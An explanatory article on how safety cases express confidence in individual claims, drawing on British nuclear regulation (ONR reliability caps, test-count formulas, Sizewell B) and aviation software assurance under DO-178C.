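# How Safety Cases State Confidence Claim by Claim, and What This Offers Frontier AI Risk Ratings

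## What a safety case claims, and what confidence in a claim means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms and medical devices, often because a regulator requires one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the factory explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which all led to recommendations that operators argue explicitly for the safety of their systems.

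The evidence in a safety case almost never proves its claims beyond doubt, so anyone who relies on the case needs to know how sure they can justifiably be that each claim is true. Engineers call this confidence. It differs from the risk that the claim describes, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Who writes a safety case and who judges it

The organisation that creates the hazard writes the case. In Britain, operating a nuclear installation requires a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Under *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for its inspectors since June 2026, the operator (the "dutyholder") owns the case and is its main user. The case must be open to independent review, and ONR's inspectors judge for themselves whether it is adequate. When ONR announced the guide in *Nuclear safety cases reset to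 remove complexity and duplication* (2026), it said it wanted safety cases to be documents that operators use again, rather than ones they write mainly to satisfy the regulator. An author, a reviewer and an inspector may therefore reach different views of the same claim.

How much a safety case has to argue depends on the style of regulation. In a goal-based regime, the law sets an outcome and the operator must show that it has achieved it. British law works this way. Employers must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* describes most nuclear licence conditions as goal setting. In a prescriptive regime, a regulator or standards body lists what developers must do, and compliance counts as safety. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, think the prescriptive approach works well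 in stable fields, where accepted practice is based on long experience, and less well where technology changes quickly.

Rushby (2015) writes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that guidelines essentially specify only the evidence a developer must produce, while a safety case adds an explicit argument for why that evidence is enough. (An assurance case is the same kind of document for any critical property, such as security.) Guidelines leave this argument unstated, known only to the committee that wrote them. The difference is important for confidence because a reader of a safety case can judge how strong each step of the argument is. Many standards also sort safety functions into integrity levels, which rise with the severity of a failure or the risk reduction needed and determine how rigorous development and checking must be.

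### The parts of a safety case, in one example

A reactor might have a computer that must shut it down when the temperature passes a limit, say 500 degrees. Several sensors feed the computer readings. If any two readings exceed the limit, the computer sets its output to "trip" and the reactor shuts down. Each time the computer has to act is called a demand, and the chance that it fails on a demand is its probability of failure on demand, or pfd.

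A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The top claim here might be that the computer has a pfd below 1 in 1,000. It is supported by subclaims that the sensors read accurately, that the program sets the output to "trip" whenever two readings exceed the limit, and that the signal arrives in time. Evidence is the facts that support the subclaims, such as calibration records, an analysis of the program's code and a test report.

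The argument connects the evidence to the claims. Bishop and colleagues distinguish deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof that the program meets its specification, from probabilistic ones, such as a failure rate calculated from tests, and qualitative ones, such as the observation that competent staff followed a recognised standard. Other things being equal, they prefer them in that order, because compliance with a standard is only indirectly linked to what the computer will do.

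Context specifies what the words in a claim mean, such as which version of the program, which reactor or which operating conditions the claim covers. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Before anyone can argue for this claim, three separate documents have to define the pump, routine use and adequate safety. Without these definitions, two readers could agree with the claim but mean different things by it.

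A step in the argument may also need a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the subclaims establish the claim above them. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example that fits the shutdown computer. Suppose the test procedure is sound, the tested program is the one in use, and the "oracle" (the means of deciding whether each test passed) is sound. These subclaims establish that the testing as a whole is sound only if nothing else could have spoiled it. That condition is a sideclaim about the world, and it needs its own evidence.

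### Two notations and the model behind them

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams in one of two notations. The British consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which links claims to subclaims and evidence through argument nodes. CAE users are expected to write out the justification for each step, sometimes at length. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. GSN calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and it has a different shape for each, as well as shapes for context, assumptions and justifications. GSN focuses more on the overall structure and lets an author connect a goal to its subgoals without a strategy in between. Rushby warns that different readers may then supply different reasons for the same step. ONR requires neither notation.

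Both draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s set out a model of everyday argument with six elements. In one of his examples, the *claim* is that a man called Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. The *grounds* are that Peterson is a Swede. The *warrant*, the rule that justifies moving from the grounds to the claim, is that scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics. The words "almost certainly" before the claim are the *qualifier*. Survey figures on religion in Sweden would be *backing* for the warrant, and a record of Peterson's Catholic baptism would be a *rebuttal*. In the case for the shutdown computer, the test report supplies the grounds and statistical theory supplies the warrant. An obvious rebuttal is that the tests did not resemble real demands.

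The qualifier is the part of Toulmin's model that expresses confidence in a claim, but Rushby observes that assurance cases do not seem to use it, even in notations whose designers accept arguments that fall short of proof. A diagram may show that a claim has support without showing how much. Rushby considers Toulmin's influence on the field unfortunate, because he sees doubts about a safety case as doubts about the world, which give no reason to loosen the rules of logic. He still wants authors to mark, in any case that is not fully deductive, which steps prove their claim and which only suggest it.

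### Risk, confidence and the confidence a decision needs

The claim "The computer fails at most once in 10,000 demands" states a level of risk. How confident people are that the claim is true is a separate quantity, and so is how confident they should be before they start the reactor.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider a protection system that survives 4,602 test demands without a failure. If its pfd were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 4,602 times, which is about 1%. A system with a higher pfd would be even less likely to manage it. The tests therefore support 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. (To read this as a probability that the claim is true, one needs a starting belief about the pfd. If every value was equally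 likely beforehand, the answer comes out almost the same.)

The same run of tests gives much less confidence in a stronger claim. With a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the chance of 4,602 successes in a row is about 63%, so confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 is only about 37%. To get back to 99%, the testers would need some 46,000 demands without a failure. For the same computer and the same evidence, confidence falls as the asserted risk gets lower, so a number such as "1 in 10,000" means little without a stated confidence.

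How much confidence is enough depends on the decision. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was licensed in the early 1990s without a written statement of how much confidence was needed. Its main protection system ran on software, and the original requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the computer, and the regulators accepted the revised claim. Extensive testing later supported it at a high confidence level. The outcome looks sound in hindsight, but there is little record of why it was. Bishop and colleagues point out that it was unclear at the time how confident the assessors were in 1 in 1,000, how confident the regulator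 needed to be, or how far confidence in 1 in 10,000 had fallen short.

After Sizewell B, a study group on computers in nuclear safety discussed a companion to ALARP, under which operators should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) that they had achieved the safety level they claimed. By 2011 nothing had come of the proposal. British guidance does now separate risk from confidence in its wording. In the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an operator who cannot show that a large release of radioactivity is physically impossible must show that it is "extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence", which states the risk and then the confidence. Another principle refers to the "required level of confidence in the safety claims". ONR expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's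 *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

### Chance in the world and uncertainty about it

The distinction between risk and confidence rests on two kinds of uncertainty, which Bloomfield and Rushby explain with a coin. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is uncertain because of chance, which specialists call *aleatory* uncertainty. If you don't know whether the coin is fair, you are also uncertain about the coin itself. This uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and is called *epistemic*.

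Software engineers were slow to accept that either applied to software. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur, so some experts once concluded that it made no sense to speak of a program's reliability. It is now widely accepted that it does make sense, because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will trigger a failure or when they will arise. The pfd measures the chance of such a failure, and confidence measures how well anyone knows the pfd. Another year of tests on the shutdown computer would not change its pfd unless they led someone to repair a fault, but could raise confidence a great deal.

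Doubt about a risk estimate can raise the chance of failure that an assessor should expect. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares assessors who all think the most likely probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.003 but differ in how sure they are. A pfd cannot fall below zero but can easily be much worse than the guess, so doubt stretches the range of plausible values mostly upwards. The average over that range is the chance of failure the assessor should expect on the next demand. It is 0.004 for a fairly sure assessor and 0.01, two and a half times as high, for a very unsure one. The exact figures depend on the bell-shaped curve (on a logarithmic scale) that the paper uses to represent belief, though it reports similar results with another skewed curve.

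### Confidence inside a claim and confidence attached to it

A writer can put confidence inside a claim, as in "we have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000". Or the writer can make an absolute claim, such as "the program contains no faults", and separately judge how likely it is to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind of confidence explicit and the second implicit.

When a claim includes a confidence level, an assessor still has to judge how likely its assumptions are to hold. The 99% from the run of 4,602 tests assumes that the oracle never missed a failure and that the tests came up as often as the same situations do in service. Suppose an assessor is only 90% sure of those assumptions and has no idea what the pfd is if they are wrong. Then the assessor can be only about 89% sure of the 1-in-1,000 figure (99% of 90%). A summary that gives only the 99% leaves out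 the larger doubt, which is whether the assumptions hold. That doubt is easy to leave out because it is a judgement and, unlike the 99%, doesn't come from a formula.

The terms "epistemic" and "aleatory" do not help much here because they are used inconsistently. Bishop and colleagues class the doubt that remains after a limited number of tests as epistemic, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby, in a worked example of the same kind, call it aleatory and reserve "epistemic" for doubts about the oracle and the test procedure. It is therefore more useful to know which doubts a confidence figure takes into account than how they are labelled.

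### Why one verdict hides weak claims

Although a regulator's decision is in the end a yes or a no, a single grade for the whole safety case hides which claims are weak. Suppose the case for the shutdown computer rests on four independent subclaims that must all be true. If an assessor has 99% confidence in three of them and 70% in the fourth, confidence that all four hold is about 68%. If the assessor has 91% confidence in each, it is about 69%. The overall figures are nearly identical, but in the first situation a single piece of work, perhaps a better check on the sensors, would fix most of the problem, while in the second every part of the argument needs attention. A verdict of "adequate" gives even less information than an overall figure. Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and advise authors to aim for roughly the same high level in every claim, which requires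 assessing each claim separately.

An explicit structure makes weak claims easier to find. ONR's earlier guide, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), notes that setting out claims, arguments and evidence can expose gaps in a demonstration of safety, but warns that a detailed structure can also give an illusion of rigour. The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had "missed the key dangers" and that preparing it with proper care would have prevented the loss.

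Most safety cases mix arguments about how the system controls its hazards with arguments about why anyone should trust the evidence, such as the competence of the staff or the quality of the tools, and the resulting bulk makes the core of the case hard to find. Hawkins would therefore keep the two apart and link them at marked points in the diagram, so that a reader can go from a claim about the shutdown computer straight to the reasons for trusting it. Bishop and colleagues had proposed much the same in their paper on goal-based cases, with one tree of claims about the system and another about the quality of the safety case. Rushby grants that separate confidence arguments make a case easier to read, but he knows of no established way to work out how much they add where the reasoning has a gap, and he suspects that authors will pile them up "just in case". He would rather they closed the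 gap, or at least identified the reasons why the claim might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters.

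## How nuclear regulators attach a confidence level to each reliability claim

In British nuclear regulation, the regulator, ONR, decides how much confidence in a claim is enough. When a computer protects a reactor, ONR sets the level of confidence that the operator must have in any figure for the computer's reliability, and limits how good a figure the operator may claim.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, presents every failure probability as a conservative estimate unless the text states otherwise. By "conservative", ONR means held with 95 to 99% confidence. An operator who claims a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 is therefore claiming at least 95% confidence that the computer's true pfd is no higher.

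When the confidence level is fixed, operators and inspectors mean the same thing by a reliability figure. They did not at Sizewell B, where experts argued about 1 in 10,000 without an agreed confidence level. Fixing the level also prevents operators, who gain most from a good figure, from choosing it themselves. The run of 4,602 tests that supports a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence also supports about 1 in 6,600 at 50%. An operator free to choose the level could therefore make a system look more than six times as reliable without running any more tests.

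The approach has been stable for years. An early issue of the guide, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), already had the same two-part procedure for justifying software and an appendix on reliability claims. The 2023 issue contains no technical changes from the one before it, and its next major review is due in December 2026.

### How good a figure an operator may claim

An operator who claims only that a computer fails on about 3 demands in 10 needs no special justification. To claim anything better, the operator has to produce evidence about how the supplier built the system and evidence from independent checks. ONR chose 3 in 10 as the threshold so that claims of around 1 in 10, which come under the international standard IEC 61508, would fall clearly within its rules.

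The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest probability of failure on demand that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It would assess a case for a lower figure if advances in software engineering made that possible.

Between these limits, the permitted claim depends on the system's class, which reflects its importance to safety. Each class has a corresponding safety integrity level (SIL) from IEC 61508, of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. The table gives ONR's limits, which are all high-confidence figures, and uses the class descriptions from ONR's 2026 draft principles.

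| Class | Role of the system | Techniques expected | Claim accepted initially | Best claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principal means of delivering a function with a principal role in nuclear safety | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | Significant contribution to such a function, or principal means of delivering a less important one | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Any other contribution to safety | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

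An operator needs more evidence to move from the initial claim to the best one. For a class 2 system at 1 in 1,000, the hardware analysis has to reach that figure, and the evidence about the software has to make a strong case, with test statistics where appropriate. For class 1, the initial claim is already the best one. IEC 61508 associates SIL 4 with pfds as low as 1 in 100,000, but a supplier who applies SIL 4 techniques in full can still claim only 1 in 10,000.

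An operator might try to get round the limits by combining small claims. Many plants have control systems that exist to run the plant but also help keep it safe. Three such systems, each with a claimed pfd of 3 in 10, would together appear to fail only 27 times in 1,000 demands, even though nobody had justified the software in any of them. ONR therefore tells inspectors to allow a combined claim of no better than about 1 in 10 for all such systems in one sequence of faults. If the operator needs a better figure, inspectors should consider whether to treat each system as a full safety system. ONR also tells inspectors to reject any claim that a system's self-checks detect 100% of hardware faults, because nobody could have high confidence in that figure for a complex system.

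### High-confidence figures and best estimates

Operators also build a risk model of the whole plant, called a probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the chances of many failures to estimate how often accidents would happen. For this analysis, ONR usually expects best estimates, at 50% confidence, instead of high-confidence figures.

The two figures serve different purposes. A high-confidence figure helps an inspector decide whether to trust one system. The plant-wide model produces a total that ONR compares with its risk limits, which came from industrial experience. ONR therefore wants operators to calculate risk realistically. Pessimism in every input would build up across the model. It could also mislead operators about which parts of the plant contribute most to the risk, because a system with little test data would look worse than an equally reliable one with plenty.

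One system can therefore have two figures from the same evidence. About 46,000 tests without a failure support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence and about 1 in 66,000 at 50%. ONR accepts a best estimate below 1 in 10,000 in particular circumstances, but only in the plant-wide model. The 1 in 10,000 cap still applies when inspectors assess the system itself.

A best estimate of this kind is more optimistic than its name suggests, because it is lower than the expected chance of failure on the next demand. If every pfd was equally likely before testing, about 6,900 tests without a failure give a 50% figure of 1 in 10,000, while the expected chance of failure is about 1.4 in 10,000.

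### How many tests a claim needs

The calculation behind the run of 4,602 tests works for any claim. A system with a pfd of exactly p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level C, the run should be long enough that this probability is no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of tests that will do:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

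For a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, the formula gives −4.60517 divided by −0.000100005, or 46,050 tests after rounding up. ONR quotes "of the order of 46,000". At 50% confidence it gives 6,932, which ONR rounds to 7,000. The rest of this table uses the same formula.

| Claimed pfd | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
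| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

(A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every pfd as equally likely needs one test fewer in each case.)

Raising confidence from 50% to 99% takes between six and seven times as many tests, whatever the pfd claimed, while claiming a pfd ten times lower takes about ten times as many. If each test took ten minutes and the tests ran one at a time without a break, the 46,050 needed for 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would take about 320 days. A pfd of 1 in 100,000 would take almost nine years at the same confidence. Testers can shorten this by running several copies of the system at once, but they still need the same number of tests.

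### When a test count is valid

The formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the demands the system will face. ONR asks for tests selected at random from realistic plant conditions, with each kind of demand appearing as often as it would in service. Suppose one real demand in 100 comes from a type of coolant leak that the testers left out, and the system always fails during such a leak. The system could pass a million tests and still have a pfd of 1 in 100.

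The tests must also be independent, so that the result of one cannot affect another. Every test therefore has to start with the system in the same state. This is difficult if the program stores earlier readings, because data left over from one test may affect the next. ONR suggests that designers plan for this from the start by making the program's calculations depend only on a short history of readings.

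The tested configuration should be the one the plant will use. Testers also need an oracle, which ONR warns can be hard to create. Much of the effort in statistical testing goes into specifying the range of tests and building the equipment to run them. The method counts failures per demand, so it does not apply to systems that run continuously, such as ordinary plant controls.

Nobody can put a real reactor through thousands of accidents, so testers may need to get their data from software that simulates how temperature, pressure and other readings change in a fault. This simulator needs validation too, as the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software points out in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position that regulators and technical organisations from nine countries maintain. Confidence in the reactor's computer therefore depends partly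 on confidence in the simulator.

The task force accepts experience from other plants as equivalent to further tests only if the earlier installations used the same functions and received the same range of inputs. It does not accept such experience as evidence that the design is good.

### Why qualitative evidence comes first

Although ONR gives exact test counts, it wants operators to rely mainly on deterministic methods, such as analysing the code and showing that the supplier followed demanding standards, and to use statistical testing as support where appropriate. It cites another international standard, IEC 61513, under which software reliability "is usually a qualitative measure".

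Simple hardware mostly fails at random, so a second identical component adds protection. Two identical copies of a program, however, contain the same faults, so they may fail together when they receive the same inputs. Analysing the code can find such a fault so that someone can remove it, whereas a long run of successful tests can only show that failures are rare in the conditions the testers chose.

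ONR organises the evidence into two "legs". One leg, production excellence, is evidence that the supplier built the system well. The supplier should have used accepted standards and a modern quality management system, and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check that it meets its specification, before delivery and again on site. If the assessment finds a weakness in how the supplier worked, the operator has to compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness.

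Independent confidence-building measures are checks on the finished product by a team with no ties to the supplier. The team examines the software, the development process and the supplier's tests, using different methods from the supplier's where possible. For example, if the supplier analysed the code with one tool, the independent team should use another, because the same tool could miss the same fault twice. Statistical testing is usually part of this leg, but an operator need not repeat it if the supplier has done it and an independent team has assessed the work.

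Both legs have to be sound. A particularly strong one may reduce what inspectors expect of the other, but cannot replace it. (If the independent checks find many faults, they weaken the claim that the supplier built the system well.)

The amount of work increases from class 3 systems to class 1. For class 3, a design review may be enough. For class 2, ONR may expect the independent team to trace how control and data pass through the program. For class 1, it also expects formal inspections, tests of values at the edge of their permitted range and an analysis of errors that could occur while the program runs. A class 1 reactor system might then undergo 12 months of on-site tests before active commissioning.

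Many of these checks require the program's source code, which makers of commercial devices may not want to release. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to get it, whatever the class. If they can't get it, they must show that they tried and that no reasonably practicable alternative exists.

The two legs provide inspectors with much more evidence than a test report would, but no formula converts that evidence into 95 or 99% confidence. Inspectors judge whether the work is broad, rigorous and strong enough to support the figure in the claim. When an operator has not done statistical testing, "high confidence" is therefore a judgement, even though it appears beside a number.

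ONR's proposed new principles may increase the role of judgement. The current principle on computer-based safety systems highly recommends statistical testing. The draft replacement keeps the two legs in simpler words but drops that recommendation. ONR's consultation document (2026) describes the revision in this area as an update of terminology and expectations, with "programmable" replacing "computer-based".

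### Sizewell B and the use of a second system

A cap of 1 in 10,000 would be a serious obstacle if a plant had to depend on one computer. At Sizewell B, the protection system as a whole needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million. Nobody could have shown this by testing, because 99% confidence would have required about 46 million tests without a failure.

The designers divided the task between two systems. The primary one, which used software, typically accounted for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, and the secondary one for 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives the required 1 in 10 million, but this is correct only if the systems fail independently. If some shared weakness made both fail on one demand in a million, the combined pfd could be no better than 1 in a million, ten times worse than the requirement.

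The justification therefore relied on the secondary system being simple and having no software. It could not share a software fault with the primary system, and engineers can analyse simple hardware much more thoroughly than a program. If both systems had been complex computers, multiplying their pfds would have been much harder to defend. According to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, the combined pfd of two such systems could be anywhere from zero, if they never fail on the same demand, up to the pfd of the more reliable one. With Sizewell B's figures, the upper end is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than the product.

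ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question, despite a great deal of research. If a plant needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 to prevent large releases of radioactive material, ONR currently expects the operator to provide a simple hardware system as well. ONR may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, after an independent study of everything that could make them fail together.

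Sizewell B shows why it is useful to cap the reliability an operator can claim for a single computer. With a cap, the rest of the required reliability has to come from another part of the plant, where evidence may be easier to obtain. Without one, an operator could spend years arguing that a program was ten times more reliable than anyone could demonstrate.

### The common position of other regulators

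The common position first appeared in 2000. It uses "shall" for requirements on which every member agrees and "should" for practices that most members support. It is slightly less strict than ONR about the cap, since operators *shall* treat claims below 1 in 10,000 with "extreme caution" but may still make them. The requirement covers only systems with a numerical reliability target.

The members are firmer about combining weak claims into a strong one. An operator may not use four systems that each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10 in place of one system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000. The operator must also assess how much the plant's overall risk would change if the reliability targets changed. This check is useful for any figure that nobody can measure exactly, because doubts about a computer's target matter less if the plant would still be acceptably safe with a computer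 ten times less reliable.

Most claims in a safety case have no failure probability, and for these the regulators rely on agreement. At the start of a project, the operator and the regulator agree on a plan that sets out what evidence the operator will use, when the operator will produce it and how it will support the case. The evidence must cover the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. Evidence counts as sufficient when all the parties find it convincing. The operator must also take account of anything that could undermine a claim, such as a failed test.

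When the evidence differs from the plan, the parties can accept an adjusted claim as broadly equivalent, change the design, add another claim to compensate, or look for more evidence. The members warn against "juggling" with assumptions during these negotiations to make a system appear safer. They also point out that a claim about how rarely a dangerous event will occur depends on the claim that the operator has identified all the relevant events, which no number of tests can settle.

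The nuclear approach is uneven. A reliability claim has a stated level of confidence, while a claim such as "the operator has identified every relevant fault" has only the agreement of its reviewers. Yet an error in the second claim could do as much damage as one in the first.

American practice is less closely tied to these rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has taken part in the task force's meetings since 2009 and publishes the common position as a technical report, but it uses the document as a reference for improving its own guidance and does not endorse it for regulatory use. ONR, in turn, refers its inspectors to an American method for analysing whether a reactor's protection systems are different enough from one another.

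### The objection that the cap is a convention

Critics can fairly object that the figure of 1 in 10,000 does not come from measurement. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software comes close to admitting this when it writes that the reliability of a computer-based system cannot be measured precisely, and that someone therefore has to decide on a limit.

The number of documents that give the figure is weak evidence for it, because they cite one another. ONR supports its cap with four references, including the common position and the international standard IEC 61226. The task force relies on a review of nuclear standards that also includes IEC 61226. The documents' agreement shows that regulators accept the figure, but not that it is a real limit on what software can achieve.

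The cap is a convention, but there are good reasons for it. It is close to the limit of what testers can practicably show, since 46,000 valid tests are a large but possible project and 460,000 are a much harder one. It also errs on the safer side. If a computer's true pfd is 1 in 100,000, the cap may force an operator to pay for a backup the plant doesn't need. When no one can tell whether the true pfd is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, that is usually better than accepting the operator's claim of 1 in 100,000 and risking the lack of a backup the plant does need.

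The cap discards information. An operator with 46,000 completed tests and another with 200,000 may both claim 1 in 10,000, although the second has much better evidence. Once a system reaches the limit, the claim gives the operator no reason to learn more about it, except where the plant-wide model can use a lower best estimate.

The label "high confidence" also covers different kinds of support. One figure may come from 46,000 tests and another from an inspector's view of how well a supplier worked. Even the test-based figure does not account for doubt about whether the tests were valid. ONR asks the operator to show that they were valid but does not ask it to quantify the remaining doubt, so an inspector who was only just satisfied and one who was almost certain would accept the same claim at the same stated confidence.

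## How aviation grades the rigour of evidence instead of stating confidence

Nobody can measure the reliability of complex software well enough, which is a problem for civil aviation as it is for nuclear regulation. Aviation regulators therefore make no numerical claim about the software. Instead, they grade each system by how bad its failure would be, and the grade determines how rigorously the developer must build and check the software. If the developer has done the required work, the regulator accepts the result, and nobody has to state how likely the software is to be free of dangerous faults.

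### From severity to a probability target

A company that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to show that the aircraft's systems are safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses terms aligned with the FAA's.

Engineers first list the "failure conditions", meaning the effects that failures could have on the aircraft and the people in or near it. A system can stop working, work wrongly or act when it should not. Rushby notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that stopping is often the least serious of these. The engineers then put each failure condition in one of five classes. The class sets a probability target for the condition and, in most cases, the level assigned to any software that could cause it.

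| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
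| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No target | E | None | None |

The target of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. All the systems together should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. The regulator then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them.

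The target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a system only just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from that system. An aircraft has many such systems, so the chance of at least one failure across all of them would be higher.

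The FAA treats these figures as aids to judgement. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability that crews or maintenance staff will make mistakes, so these hazards have no figure.

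### What a software level requires

Engineers can estimate how often a hardware system will fail by combining the known failure rates of its components, but they have no such rates for design errors. Developers can find the errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states to test. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which it defines as planned and systematic work to show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that the developer has found and corrected the errors. The FAA does not specify what level is adequate, but it says the rigour of the work should depend on how severe a failure would be.

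DO-178C, a guideline that the standards body RTCA issued in 2011, lists objectives for software, each of which calls for evidence. For example, a developer has to show that the software's requirements agree with those of the surrounding system, that they can be verified, and that each one can be traced through the design to the code and the tests. For some objectives, someone who did not develop the item has to do the checking.

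Testing also becomes stricter. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level D is much lighter because, as Rushby explains, it drops the detailed requirements that normally come between the general requirements and the code, along with all the checks on them.

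Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the guideline's warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Engineers therefore cannot use "level A" in their calculations as if it meant one failure in a billion hours. When they calculate that an aircraft meets the target, they leave out mistakes in the software.

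### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

A failure rate of one in a billion per hour means one failure about every 114,000 years on average. By the nuclear test-count formula, 99% confidence that the rate is lower than this would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a failure.

Testing many copies of a system at once still takes too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

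They also examined two shortcuts. One is to repair each fault that testing reveals and predict from the trend how reliable the program will become. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed faults. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the reliability an aircraft needs. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

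The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote on the output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the system's chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing can't show whether versions of very reliable software fail independently, because joint failures could be too frequent to meet the reliability target but still too rare to observe.

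Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an assessor can infer from failure-free operation. If the assessor knows only that a program has run for some time without failing, say 1,000 hours, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only 50%. An assessor who expects a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must have expected close to a million before the test.

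A good record of past projects adds little to that belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that chance is about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because a new project is never quite like the old ones.

### The case for leaving confidence unstated

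There is a good case for not asking for a figure that nobody can support. Developers under pressure to show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would produce that number whether or not they had the evidence, and other engineers would then multiply it by real measurements from hardware. The result would look more rigorous than the evidence justified.

Aviation also cannot easily copy the nuclear solution of a capped claim and a simple hardware backup. That solution suits a reactor because it can be made safe by shutting it down. An airliner in flight has no equivalent safe state, so its flight controls must work continuously until it lands, and a simple backup may not be able to do the same job.

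Graded rigour, by contrast, can be checked. An inspector can see whether a developer has traced every requirement to a test, and two inspectors will probably agree. Developers put their effort into finding and removing errors, mostly where an error would do the most harm. All manufacturers face the same list, so none can gain an advantage by being more optimistic about its own software.

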